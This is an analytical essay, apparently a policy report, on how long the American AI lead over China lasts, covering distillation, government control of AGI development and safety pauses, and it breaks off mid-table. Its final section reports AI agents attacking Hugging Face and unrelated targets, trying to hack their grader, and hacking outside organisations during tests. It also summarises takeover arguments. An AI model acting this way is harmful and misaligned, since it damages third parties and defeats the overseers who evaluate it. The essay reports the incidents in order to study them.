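The easiest thing for a follower to learn from a leader is that an approach works. The follower can then spend its money on that approach without paying for the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public.

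A leader's example can also persuade others to enter the field. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Published methods and open weights also save followers work. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan described how Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, a design that reduces the computing and memory a model needs. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-34B, a Chinese model, had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. But leaders read the same papers and can copy open models too, so publication narrows the gap only if followers have more to learn from them than leaders do.

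Building a model with a given level of performance gets cheaper for every developer over time. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Epoch AI, which found that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that waited a year needed only 35 to 40 per cent as much compute. Training data can get cheaper too. ChinaTalk notes that leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments for reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell to more customers at much lower prices a few months later.

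Staff who change employers take methods with them, but this doesn't clearly favour Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for price differences, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. 80,000 Hours says a growing number of China's top researchers now remain in China.

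Theft is the hardest of these to assess, because a successful spy leaves no public record. Aschenbrenner expected it to be China's main route to AGI. The other mechanisms could explain a lag of only several months without any theft, so the short lag doesn't show that he was right.

Followers still need time and compute to catch up. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

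### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the leader trains today's best model with an amount of compute C, and a follower can afford only C ÷ R. The follower's compute grows c-fold a year. Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of g each year. After t years:

follower's compute = (C ÷ R) × cᵗ

compute needed = C ÷ gᵗ

The follower matches today's frontier when these are equal, which happens when (c × g)ᵗ = R. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the time:

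t = ln R ÷ ln(c × g)

With a tenfold gap in compute, and with compute and efficiency each tripling every year, the lead lasts 2.303 ÷ 2.197 = 1.05 years, or about 12.6 months. The next table keeps the compute gap (R) at 10 and yearly compute growth (c) at 3, and changes only the efficiency gain.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Basis | Months to match today's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | Estimate by Amodei's team in 2020 | 17.1 |
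| 2.5 | Compute needed halves every nine months | 13.7 |
| 2.8 | Compute needed halves every eight months | 12.9 |
| 3 | Illustration | 12.6 |
| 4 | Amodei's estimate of 2025, which includes cheaper hardware | 11.1 |
| 6 | Illustration of faster progress | 9.6 |

Researchers disagree widely about g, but the logarithms soften the effect. Raising g from 1.68 to 6 shortens the wait by less than half.

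The formula assumes that both developers learn about better methods at the same time and use them equally well, that capability depends only on compute and efficiency, and that growth is steady. R must be the ratio of the compute each side puts into its best model, which may be very different from the ratio between two countries' compute. If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, R stays the same and so does the lag. If it grows more slowly, the lag lengthens each year.

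The formula also shows that a long lead is hard to build by denying the follower chips. With c and g at 3, a one-year lead requires 9 times the follower's compute, and a two-year lead requires 81 times. The elevenfold advantage that Anthropic forecast under tighter controls gives a lead of 13 months, close to the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. A tenfold advantage would produce a two-year lead only if the follower's compute stopped growing altogether. In that case, the lead would be 25 months with g at 3 and 15 months with g at 6.

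Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. For that gap, the formula predicts a wait of about a year, but R1 came four months after the o1 preview. The formula leaves out that the new method was itself a large gain in efficiency, and that DeepSeek got most of its benefit soon after OpenAI did.

### The half-life of a lead

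The half-life of a lead is the time after release by which a rival has matched half of a set of leading models. For each American model, the time is counted forward from its release to the first Chinese model that scores at least as high, whereas the earlier lag figures are counted back from each Chinese release.

The first eight rows of the table use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The last two use the Artificial Analysis index, which gives much shorter times. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, cites the Artificial Analysis index to show that Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in about two months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same index.

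| American model | Released | First known Chinese match | Released | Test | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Epoch AI | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Epoch AI | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Epoch AI | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Epoch AI | 7.2 |
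| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Epoch AI | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Epoch AI | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Epoch AI | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Epoch AI | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | about 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | about 3 |

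The best estimate of the half-life is 6.7 months, the median of the eight rows based on Epoch AI's index, but it is sensitive to small differences in score. For example, Qwen3-235B Thinking passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than a fifth of a point, while the uncertainty in each score is several points. The median falls to about six months if a Chinese model only has to come within one point to count as a match, and rises to almost nine months if it has to win by two points.

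Revisions to the index also change how long a lead appears to last. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points, slightly more than Qwen3.7-Max's current score. With that score, Gemini 3 Pro would have stayed ahead until Kimi K3 appeared, almost eight months after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

The table also leaves out American models that no Chinese model had matched in the available scores, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which probably makes the half-life look too short. The choice of test could shift the result in either direction. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and lost or drew on the rest. Someone who relied on one of those 12 could conclude that the American lead was already gone.

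Still, most reasonable versions of the calculation give a half-life of six to nine months, while the formula gave waits of 9.6 to 17.1 months for a tenfold gap in compute. With c and g at 3, a wait of 6.7 months implies a compute gap of about 3.4 to 1, but the actual gap is closer to 10 to 1. Either Chinese companies put an unusually large share of their chips into their best models, or help from the leaders has about the same effect as tripling their compute.

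### The distillation dispute of 2026

American companies believe that distillation provides much of this help. Distillation is an ordinary method. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its own image generator into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026). CNAS also explains that a developer can choose its prompts to copy particular skills.

Copying a leading model by training on its answers has become more useful as training has changed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower that trains on the resulting models' answers can skip much of the trial and error that produced them.

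DeepSeek's own experiments suggest that distillation can transfer much of a model's ability to a smaller one, but not all of it. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's outputs. A version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 per cent on the same set, but only 28.9 per cent on the harder AIME contest, where R1 scored 79.8 per cent.

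In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI and Google had reported similar campaigns. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months. The evidence comes largely from the American companies' own records, and they would benefit commercially from a crackdown.

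On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which The Next Web says was a week old. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House science office accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo. The office promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences. LawAI notes that the memo's author, Michael Kratsios, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. A workable law therefore has to distinguish fraudulent collection from a method that American developers use every day.

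The Chinese embassy called the White House claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes private talks in Chengdu in July at which Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

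Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from leading models give a follower a very good start in reasoning, but thinks distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation fully explains this progress, because strong reasoning models need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. It guesses that distillation is worth a several-fold increase in a follower's compute, which would be too little to close a tenfold gap.

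The Institute for Progress has made the most detailed estimate, which ChinaTalk summarises. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens it by about six and a half. In the catch-up formula, halving the wait is equivalent to replacing R with its square root, so the estimate implies that distillation has the same effect as reducing the compute gap from 16-fold to fourfold. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly thinks the American lead could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports.

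The Institute for Progress and Epoch AI reach similar answers partly because both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so neither independently confirms the other. Those experiments measure what happens when a developer trains on its own model's full reasoning, whereas American companies hide their models' full reasoning from users.

Better evidence may come in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences after learning in August of an exploit that revealed their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic said early signs suggested that distillers were collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and that the defences might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, new Chinese models should fall several months further behind.

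That test has two weaknesses. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences, and ChinaTalk describes a large grey market in China that resells access to Claude and sometimes users' conversations. The defences also came only a few months before the American rule on rented computing, so a wider gap wouldn't show which of the two had caused it. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month lag to both export controls and the distillation crackdown.

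ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. According to AI Under Heaven, Chinese media also attributed the ban to Zhang's view that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to get ahead.

### What could make leads last longer

The most important possibility is that AI starts to do most AI research. Anthropic expects this to compound the American advantage in compute. Each improvement would make the next one easier, and a developer with fewer chips could not run as many automated researchers.

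One can add this to the catch-up formula by supposing that the leader has methods its rival lacks, which make its compute a times as effective:

t = ln(R × a) ÷ ln(c × g)

If R is 10 and c and g are both 3, a threefold private advantage lengthens the lead from 12.6 months to 18.6, and a tenfold advantage lengthens it to 25. Aschenbrenner expected American algorithms to be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger within a few years, so on these assumptions he was right that those algorithms could provide a two-year lead.

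The advantage is hard to keep private. OpenAI's rivals reproduced its reasoning method in months. Automated research might produce thousands of small improvements that are harder to guess from a finished product than one large idea, but nobody has shown this yet. Followers can automate research too, and Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

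Companies could also withhold their best models. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Chinese developers had much less chance to learn from its answers. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new answers to learn from, and the balance between the two might hardly change. The American companies would also lose sales in the meantime, and their rivals could still make their own discoveries.

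Distillation is hard to prevent completely. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but its customers need to see the code the model writes and many of the actions it takes. Chinese developers can test that code, train on whatever works and continue with their own reinforcement learning. Programming is therefore among the hardest skills to protect, and it is also the one that matters most for automating AI research.

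Chinese companies may make it harder for themselves to catch up by closing their models. Anthropic sees a move toward closed models, although 80,000 Hours says most of China's leading developers still publish their best models. If they stopped, Z.ai could no longer borrow as much from DeepSeek, and each company would have to repeat more of the others' work. But closed models are easier to charge for, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Extra revenue could pay for more chips, to the extent that anyone will sell or rent them to these companies.

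### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Aschenbrenner wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI might advance from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. He imagined that the first superintelligence, before it was widely deployed, could shut down an opponent's armed forces by hacking.

The arithmetic supports him if progress accelerates enough. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so a lead of 6.7 months equals about 8 points. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the lead would be 78 points, more than twice the 37-point rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A follower less than seven months behind might then have models that are useless against the leader's.

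This acceleration has not appeared in the index so far. The frontier has advanced in a nearly straight line, and the United States has gained and lost leads of four to nine months, none of which gave it control over China. But a benchmark index could miss a sudden change in one dangerous skill, and such a change is most likely in hacking.

Mythos Preview is the closest case to date. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, and one Chinese analyst compared his country's position to sharpening swords against a Gatling gun. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3. McGuire wrote in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that American and British government testers judged it to be about six months behind in hacking. A lead of that length gave defenders time to repair software before similar tools spread,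 but it did not disarm anyone.

Aschenbrenner's claim depends on an intelligence explosion that has not happened, so events up to 2026 can't refute it. An early sign that he was right would be a sharp rise in how much frontier models improve each year while Chinese models stayed the same number of months behind. If Chinese developers sped up as much soon afterwards, the capability gap would stop widening, and the outcome would depend on what the leader had done in the few months before.

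## Government control of AGI development: forecast and outcome

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to decide how to use a lead of a few months if such a lead became decisive. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", though elsewhere in the chapter he allowed for a start as early as late 2026. He called it The Project and said his main claim was about what would happen, whether or not people liked it.

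Aschenbrenner expected the US government to react late and then very fast, as it had to Covid in 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks. He also cited the atomic bomb project. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a system that could hack critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside an American company.

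### What Aschenbrenner had in mind

His most practical reason was security. He doubted that any private company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence effort. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government facilities and physical protection for data centres. He thought security alone made a government project necessary.

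He also wanted superintelligence to be under a chain of command, because he thought it would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence and a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He expected AI to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the armed forces would have to replace it within years.

His safety argument was that, during an intelligence explosion, someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests looked ambiguous. He thought regulators would be too slow, and that competing companies would find it hard to agree to stop.

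Aschenbrenner wrote that government control need not mean literal nationalisation, though Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the project "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". Aschenbrenner compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Private companies would later develop the civilian uses.

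### The Commission's proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

The Commission mainly proposed contracts, although the name "Manhattan Project" suggests a state laboratory. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes its call for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the work national priority. This is close to Aschenbrenner's Boeing comparison.

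Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and found strong support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in regulating AI. Congress has not created the programme.

### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

"Some form of" government project could mean almost anything, so it helps to break the idea into features that one can look for:

- **Public funding:** taxpayers pay for much of the research or computing.
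- **Government direction:** officials set the research goals and can delay or stop a training run.
- **Secrecy:** researchers work under government security rules and don't publish their methods.
- **Merged laboratories:** leading developers pool their staff and chips.
- **Control over deployment:** officials decide who may use the finished model.

The Manhattan Project had all of these in some form. Two later programmes drew comparisons with it, mainly because of their size or how the government presented them.

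Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. OpenAI described it that day as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI's use, $100 billion of it immediately. The first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. By September 2025 the partners had planned sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity. The government's part was to host the announcement and promise help with power supplies.

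In an executive order of 24 November 2025, Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a government programme, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, then use it to train scientific models and build agents that test hypotheses. The subjects include nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order set a deadline of August 2026 for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem, which is a much narrower goal than AGI.

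| | Stargate | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Private investors | The Energy Department, from money Congress provides, with help from companies |
| Who directs | SoftBank for finance, OpenAI for operations | The energy secretary, under the president's science adviser |
| What they build | Data centres for OpenAI | A computing platform and AI models for science |
| Public funding | No | Yes |
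| Government direction | No | Yes, but not of frontier models |
| Secrecy | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Partly, for sensitive data and research |
| Merged laboratories | No | No; it links national laboratories and has agreements with 24 outside organisations |
| Control over deployment | No | Only over its own platform |
| Position in 2026 | OpenAI, its main user, still a private company in December | Assigned national security work in June |

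Stargate has the computing power for frontier AI but is not under government control. The government does control the Genesis Mission, but the leading companies still develop their best models outside it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed cooperation agreements with the Energy Department in December 2025 and kept their own research programmes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government became more involved in 2026, but mostly through disputes and rules about the use of finished models. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms connected with foreign adversaries. This was reportedly the first public use of the label against an American company (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable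 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026).

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction in one case, but an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it in the other. The litigation was still going on in July.

Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. In May the government signed agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified military networks, according to The White House In Audio, a podcast. The next month Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

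The memorandum also includes some of Aschenbrenner's security proposals. It calls for high-security computing facilities and for partnerships in which the government helps "willing" companies vet their staff, protect their data centres and resist distillation. But the companies keep their researchers and decide what to train.

### Control over releases

On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on frontier models. It set up a classified process for testing the models' hacking ability and invited developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version in May. He told reporters that the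 United States was ahead of China and that he would not put that lead at risk (Fortune, 2026).

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department moved much closer to mandatory licensing. Under export controls, it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

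The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public but could offer the stronger Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman did not object to extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

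Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the directive before Congress. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose and said the partial easing in late June left deeper questions unanswered.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but it is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

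At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are due to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the government gains little direct control.

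Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force will not be a research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the Force's charter limits its recommendations on incident response to powers the government already has.

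The next table scores the moves of 2026 on the same features.

| Move | Public funding | Government direction | Secrecy | Merged laboratories | Control over deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements and memorandum | For military use | Of military projects | Yes, on classified networks | No | Over military use |
| Commerce directive of June | No | No | No | No | Yes, over two models |
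| White House accord | No | No | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | For its own work | No | No | No | No; it coordinates and advises |

### Has the forecast failed?

There is strong evidence against the forecast's claims about money and organisation. Congress has not appropriated trillions for AGI, the leading developers still compete with one another, and no known team has moved to a secret site. On 1 June Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, which suggests it is not preparing to merge with its rivals. The filing doesn't rule out a defence partnership, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin are also listed companies.

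The US government has also reacted differently than Aschenbrenner expected to the triggers he described. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, which is close to the frightening demonstration he predicted. The government responded with voluntary tests and, for a few weeks, export controls. It treated distillation by Chinese companies as a reason to help American developers with security, not to take over their work.

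Supporters of the forecast can point out that Aschenbrenner never said The Project had to copy the Manhattan Project. If it can take the form of defence contracting, some of it has begun: AI companies work on classified networks, the government plans secure computing sites, and the intelligence chief coordinates policy. The June directive also showed that officials could cut off public access to a leading model in one evening, which few people in the industry would have expected a year earlier.

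The comparison with Boeing does not hold for research, however. The Pentagon tells Boeing what kind of bomber it wants and pays for the development, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide what their next models should do, pay for the training with private money, and then negotiate with the government about release. Aschenbrenner wrote that the government would be "at the helm". By early December 2026, the government could sometimes block a release, but it was not directing the research.

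The forecast remains open because it runs to the end of 2028. Its outcome also depends on how soon AGI arrives. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 needed further scrutiny. If AGI arrives later, the government project probably will too. The forecast will have come true if, by the end of 2028, officials can order a frontier developer to start, delay or stop a training run. More task forces and voluntary agreements would not be enough.

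### Would one project be safer?

A single project would make it easier to use a lead for safety. A company that pauses on its own risks losing customers to a rival that keeps going. One organisation with most of the country's chips would not face that risk from domestic rivals. It could also keep its methods from competitors more easily, since it would not have to sell every new model.

The main danger of government control is that one group would hold the most powerful technology in the country. Aschenbrenner replied that elected governments already control armed forces that could seize power, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for centuries. He thought private companies with their own superintelligence would be worse, just as private nuclear arsenals would be.

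In a footnote, Aschenbrenner wrote that a chief executive could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. His argument overlooks a similar risk in government. If AI also replaced many soldiers and officials, a president would need fewer people's cooperation, and the restraint Aschenbrenner relied on would weaken just when the government gained control of superintelligence.

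The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives both sides some evidence. A commander can't sensibly depend on a system that a company may switch off during an operation, and voters never chose Anthropic to set military policy. But because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse a use it considered dangerous, and the government had to defend its response in court. Inside a merged project, the same objection would be an internal disagreement that the public might never hear about.

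A single project would also have no competitors that might expose its mistakes, and O'Keefe's worry about lenient regulators would fully apply, because the government would be inspecting itself. The project might also alarm China more than several competing companies do. The government can provide much of the security Aschenbrenner wanted without a merger, by vetting staff and guarding data centres for separate companies, as the June memorandum proposes.

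The safety of a government project depends a good deal on who oversees it. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to act as a check and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. The government's main moves in 2026 came from the executive branch: orders, a letter to one company, a voluntary accord and a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff. The Senate had confirmed Clayton as intelligence director, but Congress did not create the task force he now leads.

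## Using a lead to buy time for safety

The democratic-lead strategy requires whoever runs the leading AI project to give up some of their lead for safety at the right moment. Aschenbrenner called this the ability to "cash in" part of a lead, either by delaying for some months or by moving compute to alignment research (making AI systems do what their developers intend). American companies paused some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, but by early December none of these pauses had lasted three months.

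### What a slowdown costs

If the rival keeps going at the same speed, the cost of a delay is simple to work out:

lead left = lead at the start − length of the delay

A country that is two years ahead of its rival and pauses work for six months still leads by 18 months when it resumes. With a four-month lead, the same pause leaves it two months behind.

A leader loses less time by moving compute to safety research than by stopping. In the catch-up formula, if compute and efficiency each triple every year, a leader that moves half of its training compute to alignment loses about 3.8 months (ln 2 ÷ ln 9 of a year), however long its lead was.

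| Lead at the start (months) | Left after a six-month stop | Left after moving half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 20.2 |
| 12 | 6 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.2 |

Most estimates from 2026 put China four to eight months behind, so the bottom two rows are closest to the real position.

The figures are too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on American ones, because Chinese developers then have less to copy when the Americans slow down. If they moved at half speed during a six-month American stop, for example, the American lead would shrink by only three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, so the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

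Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic still. He argues that America's real advantage is having nine times as much compute as China, which matters more as AI systems take over research, and that America may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. This objection is serious because a single developer with all of China's chips could have matched a typical American developer at the end of 2025.

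### Tegmark's objection

All of this assumes that the extra months would be enough to make the technology safe. Max Tegmark disputed that in October 2024, in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. His argument has four premises:

1. Developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
2. An AGI that nobody controls will by default take power from everyone, including the country that built it.
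3. If the West races to build AGI first, China will almost certainly race too.
4. Both sides will then cut corners on safety, which makes a solution in time even less likely.

Tegmark concluded that the entente strategy would start a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He based the first premise partly on his research group's AI safety work since 2017. He also argued that companies mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, rather than not to want harmful things.

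Tegmark proposed that countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, as fast as they like. Each government would set safety standards for it, as it does for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, like the ones regulators require for nuclear reactors. Tegmark thought the United States and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow. He thought this would be worth it even if it meant waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

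Supporters of the strategy accept much of what Tegmark says about the danger, but they reply that a lead makes a slowdown possible. Two countries in a close race will each be afraid to stop, whereas a country two years ahead can stop without trusting its rival to do the same. Tegmark's plan works only if both governments hold back, and a government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power has a strong reason to doubt that the other will.

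The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long the safety work takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the work would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, even Aschenbrenner's two years would not be enough. A reader of Tegmark's essay raised another point of disagreement: whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more may accept a race that Tegmark would not.

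### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that by late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organisations during tests.

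These incidents support Tegmark's first premise, since developers had not solved the problem of control. But the companies' response fits his fourth premise less well, because several of them slowed down.

In August OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

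OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged the pause set it back against competitors. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

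On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These transfers matter because a delay alone doesn't make a model safer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a company that trains less could use the spare compute to serve more customers instead of doing safety research.

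| Pause | Who decided | Length | Role of the lead over China |
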